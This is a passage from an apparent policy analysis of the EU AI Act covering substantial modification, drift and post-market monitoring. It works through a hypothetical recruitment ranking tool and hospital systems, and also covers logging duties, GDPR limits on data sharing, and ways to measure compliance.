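Version 1.1 is more accurate overall but has a higher error rate for the group that the tool already treated worst. If the initial assessment provided for retraining and limited the error rate for each group, the provider can check the new figures against those limits. If it provided for retraining but limited only the overall error rate, the provider has a weak argument that it foresaw the change, because it did not foresee this effect, and Annex IV requires a description of changes to performance as well as to the system. If the assessment did not provide for retraining at all, the higher error rate for one group is a good reason to treat the change as substantial.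 Schnurr proposes a significant change in bias as one criterion for the Commission's guidance.

HR staff can also alter the tool without any new code or data. In Schnurr's third variant, they use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Settings within the range that the vendor tested are plainly foreseen. If the vendor offers a wider range than it tested, its own assessment has a gap, and it would be unfair to make the employer a provider for using a setting that came with the product. Less obviously, lowering the cut-off can affect human oversight under Article 14, because recruiters who receive 60 names instead of 20, and no more time, will look at each less carefully.

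The last variant is probably the most common. The provider replaces the general-purpose AI model underlying its tool with a newer version, and this significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The provider can hardly describe such a change in detail beforehand, because the new model may not exist at the time of the assessment. It can commit to a test that any replacement must pass, but that commitment gives little information about how the tool will behave with an unknown model. Replacing the model should therefore normally lead to a new assessment, even if the average result improves. The ranking tool's provider should also fix the model version in its contract with the supplier. Otherwise the supplier could replace the model, and so change the tool, without the provider knowing.

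### A change in a neighbouring system

Schnurr's hospital example involves four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. Before surgery, System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications. System B suggests anaesthetic doses, which are more cautious for patients whom System A rates as high-risk. On the ward, System C monitors vital signs. It uses tight alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to spare staff needless alarms. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds.

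The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score now means something different. Suppose System A used to rate 300 of every 1,000 elderly patients as high-risk and now rates 200 that way. System C now applies its looser thresholds to the other 100. Its vendor tested those thresholds on patients whom the old System A rated low-risk, so the alarm may come too late for some of these 100.

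No one in this chain has made a substantial modification. System A's vendor planned its update, the other vendors changed nothing, and the hospital left its systems connected. One could treat the four systems as a single AI system with the hospital as its provider, but the hospital would then have to assess software it probably cannot inspect. Schnurr leaves open where to locate the modification and who should be responsible for it.

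Monitoring is a better remedy here than reassessment. Article 72(2) requires a provider's monitoring to cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant. System C's vendor can only do this if it learns that System A has changed, and Schnurr finds that the Act largely doesn't specify how companies should notify one another. The hospital deals with all four vendors, so it could require each of them by contract to announce updates.

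### When nothing in the system changes

Drift does not meet step 1 of the test, because a shift in the mix of applicants can push the error rate past the provider's limit without any change to the tool. Article 43(4) refers to changes to a system "and its performance". This wording treats the two as different things, which counts against the argument that worse performance is itself a change to the system.

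US hospitals saw a version of this problem in 2020. Many used an alarm from the software company Epic that estimates whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that total daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The study counted alerts, not errors, and some of the increase may have come from sicker patients. But *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, after Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and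 bacterial sepsis.

Requiring a repeat of the conformity assessment would have done little for those patients. The hospital needed to notice the problem and turn off the model, and it did both. The AI Act likewise requires a provider that discovers such a decline to correct it, so the gap in Article 3(23) is narrower than it first looks. The gap matters most when the decline is slow and nobody is measuring it, because no event then forces the provider to re-examine its evidence.

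The gap also gives providers an incentive to leave a drifting tool alone, because retraining it may be a substantial modification, while leaving it alone never is. Providers therefore have a strong reason to plan for retraining in the initial assessment, which removes this incentive.

### How much to authorise in advance

Providers can decide how many future changes to cover in the initial assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it determines who bears the cost of later reassessments. If the ranking tool's provider covers only version 1.0 at its default settings, its evidence closely matches its product. But the provider must then consider whether each retraining requires a new assessment, and an employer that adjusts the tool risks becoming a provider. If the provider also covers retraining, a range of settings and new job types, both the provider and employers can make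 these changes quickly, including to counter drift.

A broad assessment risks letting the provider make almost any later change without a new assessment. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, considers it "practically untenable" to anticipate and analyse every permissible change, especially for generative AI. A provider that tried would either produce an enormous file or resort to phrases such as "routine improvements to the model", which are too vague for an authority to check. Under internal control, no outsider would review this wording before the tool went on sale.

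The US Food and Drug Administration uses change control plans for medical software that learns. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the manufacturer specifies both the kinds of change it expects and the methods for making them safely. A similar plan for the ranking tool could allow retraining every quarter on applications of the same kind, for the same jobs, with no new data sources. The provider would test each version on 2,000 newly reviewed applications and release it only if the overall error rate was at most 5% and the rate for people with a gap was at most 15%. Version 1.1 in the table would fail this test, despite its better average error rate.

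The plan should also compare each release with version 1.0. If it only requires each release to be no more than 0.3 percentage points worse than the one before, three releases could raise the error rate from 4.0% to 4.9% and use up nearly all of the provider's margin. As a backstop, Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification.

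Schnurr would otherwise keep routine updates outside the regime, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. The paper's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others, and such companies would benefit from a permissive rule. The argument is still sound for changes with a specified test and a fixed limit. It is much less convincing for a new underlying model or a new source of data, which should stay outside the plan because the provider cannot yet know what could go wrong.

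### Other ways to draw the line

Ferrario approaches the problem through philosophy, where people have long argued about whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. On this account, an AI system remains the same system as long as it keeps three things:

- its function;
- its "trustworthiness profile", meaning the requirements that define correct functioning in its context;
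- its trustworthiness level, a grade that combines measurements such as accuracy, safety and fairness.

Each grade covers a broad range, so a slight dip in accuracy changes nothing, but a fall to a lower grade would prompt a new conformity assessment. Because the grade depends on how the system performs, not on whether anyone has edited it, Ferrario's criterion also covers a case that Article 3(23) misses, in which drift alone could make it a different system.

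The combined grade is the weak part of the proposal. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one dimension can be tolerable if the others remain high, but under the Section 2 requirements, good cybersecurity cannot make up for inaccurate rankings. Applied strictly, the criterion would also penalise improvement, because a system becomes new when its grade rises. Ferrario leaves the choice of measures, weights and boundaries to context and asks only that providers declare and justify them in a standard format, so the hardest decisions would remain with the company that wants to avoid a reassessment.

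A change that needs no new assessment can still cause problems for the people who use the system. Ferrario and Hatherley describe "update opacity", in which expert users cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. In their hypothetical example, a hospital has used an AI system for stroke triage for eight months. The provider retrains it after the hospital upgrades its scanners, and overall performance improves slightly. But the system now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients, and borderline recommendations flip. Four days later, a doctor unaware of the update relies on the system, and a patient who should have been transferred deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its assessed limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff on the original version.

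The Act only partly deals with this. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe any pre-determined changes, so deployers learn what kinds of update to expect. They do not necessarily learn that one took place last night. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the provider disclose an update whenever its measurements have moved far enough from those at deployment:

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the set after update i, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is a threshold inside the permitted limits. One simple distance is the sum of the absolute differences. For version 1.1 of the ranking tool, the overall error rate changed by 0.2 percentage points and the error rate for people with a gap changed by 5 points, so the distance is 5.2. With a threshold of 3, the provider would have to tell the 12 employers. If the provider tracked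 only the overall rate, the distance would be 0.2 and it would not have to tell them.

The rule can also miss a change it is meant to catch if it compares only error rates. Suppose version 1.2 again misranks 80 of the same 2,000 applications, but none of the 80 that version 1.0 misranked. The error rate is unchanged, yet 160 applicants have gone from a right ranking to a wrong one or the reverse. One of the measurements therefore has to compare the two versions case by case. Ferrario and Hatherley do not specify the measures or the threshold, and they acknowledge that their rule determines when to disclose but not what to say or how.

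Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, deal most directly with drift. Their scheme is for autonomous robots, though much of it would carry over to software. They treat the certified state of a system as a region, B, and define the system's deviation at time t as its distance from that region:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

S(t) is the system's current state, and the distance is zero while the system stays inside the region. Eide and Holt track deviation in the model, in its tested abilities, in its performance at work and in its environment. They also match the response to the kind of trouble:

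| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Breach of a hard safety limit, such as a collision | Immediate transition to a safe state |
| Extreme deviation in one ability | Narrower permitted use and mandatory re-evaluation |
| Large, fast and linked deviations across subsystems | Staged restriction, up to loss of authorisation |
| Moderate rise in a combined risk score | More monitoring or human oversight |
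| Gradual change in the environment | Recertification, or a revision of the conditions of use |

The last row matters most here. When the environment has drifted, Eide and Holt conclude that the old certification no longer provides a valid baseline and call for a new one, without treating the system as defective. For the ranking tool, a large enough rise in applicants with career gaps would lead to a new assessment even if the provider had not changed the software. The AI Act has no such trigger, but a provider could write one into its own quality management procedures.

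An organisation using Eide and Holt's triggers would have to supply the numbers itself. Eide and Holt have no deployment data, propose no validated thresholds and have not tested whether the triggers detect what they should. They also concede that what they call deviation is a collection of indirect indicators, not a single computable quantity. They do not settle which of these tasks would fall to the provider and which to the deployer.

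### Systems already on the market

For systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin to apply, the trigger in Article 111(2) is "significant changes in their designs". Recital 177 says this is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That is of limited help because Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification by comparison with the initial conformity assessment, which these older systems never had.

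Suppose a rival company starts selling its own ranking tool in November 2027 without a conformity assessment, then retrains it in 2028. On a strict reading, the retraining does not count as a planned change, because there was no assessment in which the company could have foreseen it. Almost any change that bears on the Section 2 requirements would then bring the tool under the Act. The alternative is to accept the company's earlier development plans in place of an assessment, but that would reward anyone who wrote a sufficiently vague plan before the deadline. The strict reading seems better, because the exception for planned changes covers only changes the provider has assessed. It is also unclear whether a new purpose alone, with no redesign, would count as a change in "design".

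Another difficulty is that all later units of a "type and model" take the first unit's date of sale. Ferrario observes that the Act has no criterion for deciding when two stand-alone systems are the same at a given time. If the rival sells a differently configured version to a new employer in 2029, it will want to call that version another unit of the 2027 model.

The rival has a stronger incentive than providers of newer systems to leave a drifting tool unrepaired. The provider of an assessed tool must correct any decline it discovers. The Act imposes no such duty on the rival while its tool remains outside the Act's scope, and retraining could bring the tool within scope. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to the rival, but they do not require it to measure the tool's error rate every month.

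### The missing guidelines

The Commission must develop guidelines on substantial modification, according to the European Commission's *Article 96*, an online copy of the amended provision. In January 2026, the Commission promised in *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) to provide guidance on a broad range of practical questions during the year. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government page, includes updates and modifications to existing systems in its list of planned guidance. The Commission released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026, but it does not appear to have issued any on substantial modification by early December 2026.

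Schnurr recommends that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. They should cover changes to the model, the surrounding software, the safeguards and the organisation, including who oversees the system. The guidelines could also draw on the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification very similarly. Under that draft, a software update is more likely to be substantial if it enables new kinds of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more serious.

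A provider could apply the same method to the ranking tool now by recording, for each release, which risks are new, which have grown and which tests support those conclusions. If an authority later disagreed, it could at least see why the provider thought the change was minor.

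## Planning post-market monitoring and obtaining the data

The ranking tool's provider needs data from live use to learn how the tool performs on this month's applicants, and the 12 employers hold much of that data. Article 72 makes the provider responsible for collecting it but does not oblige the employers to hand it over.

### What Article 72 asks for

The main duties take up two short paragraphs of the amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 72* reproduces online.

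Monitoring must be "proportionate" to the nature of the technology and the risks of the system. The provider's size is not one of these criteria, but it has some effect because Article 17 makes monitoring part of the quality management system. Under the amended Article 17(2), a company can implement that system in proportion to its size, provided it keeps the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. A provider with ten staff could therefore run its monitoring from a spreadsheet, but it would still have to cover applicants with a gap in their work history, for whom its own test found a 15% error rate, because that risk does not depend on the company's size.

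The provider must gather data "actively and systematically", so it cannot just wait for complaints.

The data "may be provided by deployers", which allows them to supply it but does not require them to. It can also come from other sources, including the provider's own servers, expert reviews, complaints and published research.

The provider must also analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, as in the hospital example, and Recital 155 adds "other devices and software". For the ranking tool, this could include an advertising system that decides who sees the job, and arguably the chatbots that applicants use to write their applications. This duty does not give the provider a right to data from the other systems.

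Finally, the duty does not cover "sensitive operational data" of law enforcement authorities. The exclusion applies only to the data, so a company that sells face recognition to the police must still monitor the system, but may never learn whether a match led to the right person. Public authorities may see more than the company, because the European Commission's *Article 26* requires police forces that search recorded footage with such a system to document each use and report annually to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. These reports also exclude sensitive operational data.

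### Live measurement or periodic review

The Act's wording gives good grounds for thinking that Article 72 requires live measurement. The article refers to "continuous compliance" and to performance throughout the system's lifetime. Article 3(25) defines the purpose of monitoring as identifying any need for immediate action, which a provider can hardly do if it checks for problems only once a year. The Act also requires automatic logs, partly to facilitate this monitoring.

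Some technical proposals take a similar view. Eide and Holt present their scheme for robots as a measurement architecture that puts Article 72 into practice. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes a framework for monitoring the compliance of language models as they run, and cites Article 9(2), which calls risk management a "continuous iterative process".

The grounds for allowing periodic review are stronger:

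- In Article 72(2), "continuous" describes the compliance, while the provider's task is to "evaluate" it. An accountant can likewise check once a year whether a company kept proper books all year.
- Article 3(25), as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* quotes it, defines monitoring as activities to "collect and review experience" from use. One reviews experience after the event.
- Article 9(2) goes on to require "regular systematic review and updating", so the Act itself uses "continuous" for a process made up of regular reviews.
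- The amended Article 29(4) uses "continuous compliance" for notified bodies. They must update their documents whenever relevant changes occur, so that authorities can verify it. Nobody would read that as a demand for live measurement.
- A provider cannot measure some of the Section 2 requirements live, such as whether the instructions for use are clear.

The technical proposals do not contradict this. Eide and Holt offer their scheme as one way operators "may satisfy" Article 72, and a method can be a good way to comply without being compulsory.

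Periodic review is therefore lawful, but the interval has to suit the risk. Suppose the ranking tool's error rate jumps from 4% to 7% the day after a review, so that it misranks an extra 600 people a month. A provider could detect the change after about 600 extra errors with monthly reviews, but only after about 7,200 with yearly reviews. The provider would probably struggle to defend the yearly interval as proportionate. For a safety component that can injure someone within seconds, proportionality may require live measurement.

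Most providers will combine automated monitoring with expert review. Software can count daily, at almost no cost, how many applicants have a gap in their work history, while experts review a sample of rankings each month.

### A plan written before the first sale

Article 72(3) makes the monitoring plan part of the technical documentation, so the ranking tool's provider must have the plan ready for the assessment in January 2028, when it may not have any customers yet.

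This lets an authority compare what the provider promised with what it later did. It also means the provider must decide what data it needs from employers before it negotiates with them, and should include those needs in its standard contract. If a planned data source turns out not to exist, the provider can revise the plan. A revision does not change the AI system, so it does not by itself require a new conformity assessment. The provider should still keep the old version and record why it changed, since otherwise it could quietly drop any measurement that gave unfavourable results.

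The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendments replaced this with the guidance and voluntary template due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council argue that the change gives providers more flexibility to fit monitoring to their organisation.

In the meantime, there is little to go on. Ferrario observes that the Act gives only the scope of the plan and some general governance recommendations. Annex IV asks for a "detailed description" of the monitoring system, but the provider has to decide:

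- which records it will collect, and from whom;
- how often someone will review them, and who that is;
- which results will start an investigation;
- what it will do about an employer that sends nothing;
- how long it will monitor old versions that employers still use.

A plan in which the provider merely promises to "monitor performance regularly and act where appropriate" leaves all of these questions open. An authority could reject it even without a binding template, because it is neither detailed nor systematic. But the authority would have to argue the point, whereas a binding list would have made the omissions obvious. The voluntary template will probably become the usual benchmark, because a provider that leaves out one of its elements should expect to explain why.

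### What medical-device makers already do

Article 72 is worded much like the monitoring rules in Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the EU's medical device regulation. Both require a proportionate system that actively and systematically gathers data over a product's lifetime, but the medical device regulation is more specific about what manufacturers must do with the data.

| | Medical device regulation | AI Act |
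|---|---|---|
| Contents of the plan | An annex lists them, including indicators, threshold values and methods for investigating complaints | The provider decides, with a voluntary template to come |
| Regular report | At least yearly for the two highest-risk classes and every two years for the class below | None |
| Rise in less serious incidents | The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase | No equivalent duty |
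| Role of users | Member states encourage professionals and patients to report serious incidents | Deployers must monitor and, where relevant, inform the provider |

The most important difference is the regular report. A manufacturer of a high-risk device must analyse its data and report its conclusions at least once a year, even if nothing has gone wrong. The ranking tool's provider has no such deadline unless it sets one in its plan. The AI Act is stricter about users, at least on paper. The medical rules also support the interpretation that monitoring under Article 72 can be periodic, since they require "continuous reassessment" of benefits and risks but pair it with reports at fixed intervals.

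Article 72(4) lets makers of products covered by Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices, build AI monitoring into an existing plan if this achieves an equivalent level of protection. Financial institutions can do the same for systems in point 5 of Annex III, such as credit scoring. Article 72(4) still describes both groups as "using the template", wording left over from when the template was going to be binding. Since the legislators now call the template voluntary, it would be odd if only these providers had to use it.

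For an AI system that reads scans, the existing medical plan probably already tracks missed diagnoses. The manufacturer would need to add anything in the Section 2 requirements that the plan does not cover, such as whether doctors can still oversee the system effectively. A recruitment provider has no sectoral plan to build on, but it can use the medical annex's list of contents until the Commission's template is available.

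### What the tool has to log

Monitoring starts with the records that the system creates automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, facilitating post-market monitoring, and helping deployers monitor the system's operation.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of the ranking tool decides what to log.

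Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a recruitment system that shows why this decision matters. They worked with the software and compliance teams of an Italian bank, and divide the process into five stages:

1. the system extracts information from the CV and the job description;
2. it converts that information into numbers that it can compare;
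3. it scores each applicant;
4. it produces a shortlist;
5. a human recruiter decides.

If the log contains only the final rank, an expert can see that the tool placed an applicant too low but not why. The scoring model may have undervalued three years of shop work, or the first stage may have failed to read that part of the CV. These faults need different fixes, so the tool should log the result of each stage, the tool's version, the employer's settings and what the recruiter did next.

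When a stage relies on another company's general-purpose AI model, Punzi and colleagues find that the provider may lack the technical information it needs to show compliance, both before sale and during use. The amended Article 25(4) helps somewhat by requiring a written agreement with the supplier on information and technical access. The 2026 amendments also introduced fines for breaching this rule. The Act requires no similar agreement between the provider and the employers that use its tool.

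Two draft standards cover logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026. The European one, prEN 18229-1, went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, with publication forecast for 30 May 2027. As Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification, while prEN 18229-1 relates it to the AI Act and contains the mapping needed for a presumption of conformity.

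The sample text in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging. The standard would require providers to determine how much traceability their system needs and to keep reassessing which events to log. These events could include changes in prediction accuracy and data quality, or an expected change that does not occur. For example, a sudden absence of applicants over 50 could be worth logging.

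The draft explains traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs that meet this test could show that version 1.0 ranked an applicant for a shop job using approved settings, but not that the ranking was right.

### Keeping logs until the outcome arrives

Providers and employers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a copy of that article of the Act, also requires providers to choose a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and Article 26(6) sets the same rule for deployers. Who controls the logs depends mainly on where the software runs. The provider will usually control them if the ranking tool runs on the provider's servers, but may have no logs if an employer installs the tool on its own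 computers.

Keeping logs for only six months is too short to evaluate many hiring decisions. For example, a woman applies on 1 March 2028 and starts work on 1 April with a six-month probation period. Her employer decides at the end of September whether to keep her. A provider that deletes logs after six months will have deleted the logs of her application on 1 September, so it can no longer compare the tool's ranking of her with how she performed in the job.

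For irreversible harm, the draft standard would require providers to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Losing a job to another applicant is arguably irreversible, since the employer will rarely reopen the post. Even without the standard, the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" support a longer period. For the ranking tool, a year seems reasonable because it covers recruitment, probation and some delay before the employer reports the result.

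The provider can keep the log entries for a year and delete most of the CVs much sooner. An expert cannot review a ranking without seeing the application, so the provider should draw its review sample before deleting the applications and keep only the sampled ones longer.

### What employers have to pass on

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider in accordance with Article 72. This is somewhat circular, since Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. An employer using a hiring tool plainly has to report that the tool has started to reject every applicant from one town, but it is much less clear that the employer must send the provider a monthly file showing whom it hired.

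The provider can use the instructions for use to help it obtain monitoring data. Under Article 13, these must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The provider can also specify what an employer should check each month and where to report the findings. The employer's duty to monitor depends on these instructions, so vague wording leaves it unclear what the employer must do.

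The provider needs a contract to obtain anything beyond that. A large retailer may refuse to supply hiring outcomes, and a provider that insists could lose the sale to a competitor that asks for no such data. Article 72 still requires monitoring if the retailer refuses, so the provider would have to rely on other sources.

Some employers also misunderstand their role. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that many deployers regard these duties as "the vendor's job" and have gaps in their evidence of how they use, monitor and log their systems. This claim is based on one adviser's experience with clients, not a survey, but it is plausible because an HR department that buys software with a CE marking will naturally assume that someone else has checked it.

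### Data protection limits on reuse

Most of these records are personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, identifies many overlaps between the two laws and some tension. Monitoring is one area of tension, because it becomes more reliable with more data kept for longer, while the GDPR requires organisations to collect only the data they need and delete it when they no longer need it. Article 72 does not override these rules, because the amended Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two specific provisions, neither of which is Article 72.

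Applicants send in their CVs to get a job, not to help a software company check its product. A provider that only runs the tool for an employer is normally a "processor", which handles data on the employer's behalf. If it also uses the applications for its own monitoring, it decides the purpose itself and probably becomes a "controller", with its own duties towards applicants. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) call for a case-by-case analysis when several organisations help to build a training dataset. The same approach makes sense here because the roles depend on the facts.

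As a controller, the provider needs a legal basis, and the best candidate is Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, which covers processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation. Article 72 may be specific enough to count as such an obligation even though it never says which data to collect, because the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept a similarly open-ended duty as a legal basis. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to take appropriate measures to protect children, and the board allows them to process personal data for this if they can demonstrate that the processing is necessary and proportionate. It also warns them not to use that duty alone to justify storing users' ages permanently. By analogy, the provider could review a sample of applications under Article 72 but could not keep every CV indefinitely.

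An employer that shares hiring outcomes is in a weaker position, because Article 26(5) does not clearly require it to. It may have to rely on legitimate interests, which requires that the employer or a third party has a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the applicants' rights do not override it. The employer has a reasonable case if it sends coded records without names, but a much weaker one if it sends full personnel files.

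National employment law can add further limits. Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows member states to keep rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Employers in two countries may therefore have to respond differently to the same provider's request for monitoring data.

Some precautions help whatever the legal basis. The provider can remove names, photographs and addresses before experts see an application. It can also replace each name with a code and leave the key with the employer, which then reports only the code and the outcome, such as whether the applicant passed probation. The coded records are still personal data if the provider can match them to applications on its own servers. Applicants also need to know that their data will be reused. Article 26(11) already requires employers to tell them that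 a high-risk system is involved, so the same notice could explain the monitoring.

### Checking for bias without sharing sensitive data

The provider can use the CVs alone to check error rates for people with a gap in their work history, but not for groups defined by ethnicity, religion or disability, which few CVs state. The GDPR treats these as "special categories" of data, which organisations may not process without a specific exception.

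Article 4a, added in 2026, provides one for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces a narrower rule that covered only providers of high-risk systems, and adds deployers and the makers of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
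- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

It is uncertain whether a provider can use Article 4a for monitoring. The part that applies to providers of high-risk systems refers to Article 10(2), which concerns training, validation and testing data. The Act defines testing data as data for an evaluation before sale, so a check of live rankings in 2029 does not clearly qualify. However, the provider has to evaluate continuous compliance with all of Section 2, and the recital describes the legal basis broadly, linking it to the duty to detect, prevent and correct bias. This gives the provider a reasonable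 argument for using Article 4a in monitoring, but it should not rely on that argument without advice.

An employer's right to check for bias is clearer, because the part of Article 4a that covers deployers does not depend on Article 10. But that part creates no obligation to check. The provider therefore has to monitor without the sensitive data, which the employer could lawfully use but does not have to. The two cannot simply pool their records, because other parties are banned from accessing the data.

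They can get around this by exchanging totals. The provider's experts review a sample of rankings and send each employer the verdicts on its own applicants. The employer matches these with ethnicity data that applicants gave voluntarily, and returns only the counts. In this example, three employers take part:

| | Minority applicants misranked | Other applicants misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 5 of 60 | 7 of 180 |
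| Employer B | 4 of 50 | 6 of 150 |
| Employer C | 3 of 40 | 5 of 120 |
| Total | 12 of 150 (8%) | 18 of 450 (4%) |

The provider learns that the tool's error rate in the sample was twice as high for minority applicants, without seeing anyone's ethnicity. No single employer's figures would have been very convincing. A count as low as three may still allow someone to identify the people counted, especially at a small employer. Employers could leave out very small counts, but the totals would then be less complete. Employers also learn which of their own applicants the tool misranked, which some may prefer not to know.

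### The records for the ranking tool

The table below assumes the tool runs on the provider's servers. The final column lists the most defensible basis for sharing each record. Neither the courts nor the Commission has settled most of these points.

| Record | Who holds it | How long | Basis for sharing or reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and CV | Employer; provider on its behalf | Employer's retention period; longer for the review sample | For the provider's own monitoring: GDPR Article 6(1)(c) with Article 72 |
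| Log of scores, rank, version and settings | Provider | At least six months; a year is better | Same as above |
| Recruiter's actions in the tool | Provider | Same as the log | Same as above, subject to national rules protecting workers |
| Faults and complaints | Employer, unless the applicant contacts the provider | Until the investigation ends | Article 26(5) |
| Interview and hiring result | Employer | Employer's retention period | Contract, plus legitimate interests under the GDPR; coded records only |
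| Result of probation | Employer | As employment law allows | Same as above, but harder to justify; totals are safer |
| Ethnicity, religion or disability | Employer, if it collects them at all | Until it corrects the bias or the retention period ends | No sharing of individual records (Article 4a); anonymous totals only |
| Expert verdicts on sampled rankings | Provider | A year for individual verdicts; ten years for results in the technical documentation | Provider's own record; it may return verdicts to the employer concerned |
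| Notice of changes to an underlying AI model | Model supplier, then provider | As long as the technical documentation | Written agreement under Article 25(4) |

A contract gives the provider a right to receive data from the employer but does not provide a legal basis under the GDPR, because the applicants are not parties to it. The rows for hiring and probation results therefore need both a contract and a legal basis.

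The provider should expect gaps in the data employers send. If only five of the 12 employers send hiring results, and those five account for 9,000 of the 20,000 monthly applications, the results may not represent the other 11,000. Employers that keep good records may also supervise the tool more carefully. The plan should state which employers send nothing and how the provider will cover them. Expert review is the most dependable substitute because the provider already stores the applications from all 12 employers and can sample from each.

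## Turning the legal requirements into measurements

The ranking tool's provider now has logs, expert verdicts and whatever the employers send, and must decide what to compute from them. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a German research institute's guide to the article on accuracy, divides the evidence into points with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an alert system exists, and points that need a judgment in context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's intended use. The same division applies to all seven articles.

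| Article | What live data can show about the ranking tool | What needs documents or inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Whether known risks stay within their limits, such as the error rate for people with a gap in their work history | Whether the provider looked for the right risks and was right to accept those that remain |
| 10, data | How far current applicants differ from those in the test data | How the provider collected, labelled and examined its data |
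| 11, technical documentation | Whether the version in use is the version in the file | Whether the file is accurate and complete |
| 12, record-keeping | Share of rankings with a complete log entry | Whether the tool logs the right events |
| 13, information for deployers | Share of rankings for jobs outside the intended purpose | Whether a recruiter can understand the instructions |
| 14, human oversight | How often recruiters depart from the ranking | Whether they have the skill, time and authority to do so |
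| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Error rate in a reviewed sample; stability of repeated rankings; detected attacks | Whether the declared accuracy is appropriate and the defences are adequate |

Log completeness is the easiest of these to measure, but the provider needs an independent count of rankings, because those the tool failed to log can't be counted from the log alone. If employers' own systems show 20,000 ranked applications and the log has 19,900 entries, the log is 99.5% complete. That small gap may matter more if all 100 missing entries come from times when the tool malfunctioned.

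The provider can measure part of robustness without knowing which rankings are correct. It can rerun the same 200 old applications every night and check that the rankings change only when the tool's version does, or submit one CV in two layouts and compare the results. Punzi and colleagues list similar evidence for recruitment tools, including tests that detect a decline after a supplier changes its model. These tests detect instability, but a tool that is consistently wrong will pass them.

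Nobody can tell from a system's outputs whether its provider's risk management or data governance is adequate. Two tools may both have a 4% error rate, one because its provider studied its failures and fixed them, the other because its applicants have so far been easy to rank. Bad results are more informative than good ones. If a tool misranks 15% of a group that is missing from the risk file, the provider's risk management was probably incomplete.

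Punzi and colleagues' toolkit for Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV has 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions, many of them about reasons, such as why the provider chose certain labels for its test data. By contrast, *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) offers 43 pass-or-fail checks that software can run. One of them verifies that a general-purpose model's supplier has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, though a person still has to judge the summary's quality.

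### The provider's own figures as the yardstick

The Act sets no maximum error rate, so a system is judged mainly against the accuracy its provider declares in the instructions for use. *Article 15* (European Commission) only requires the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and measurement methods. The standards may not set a limit either. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

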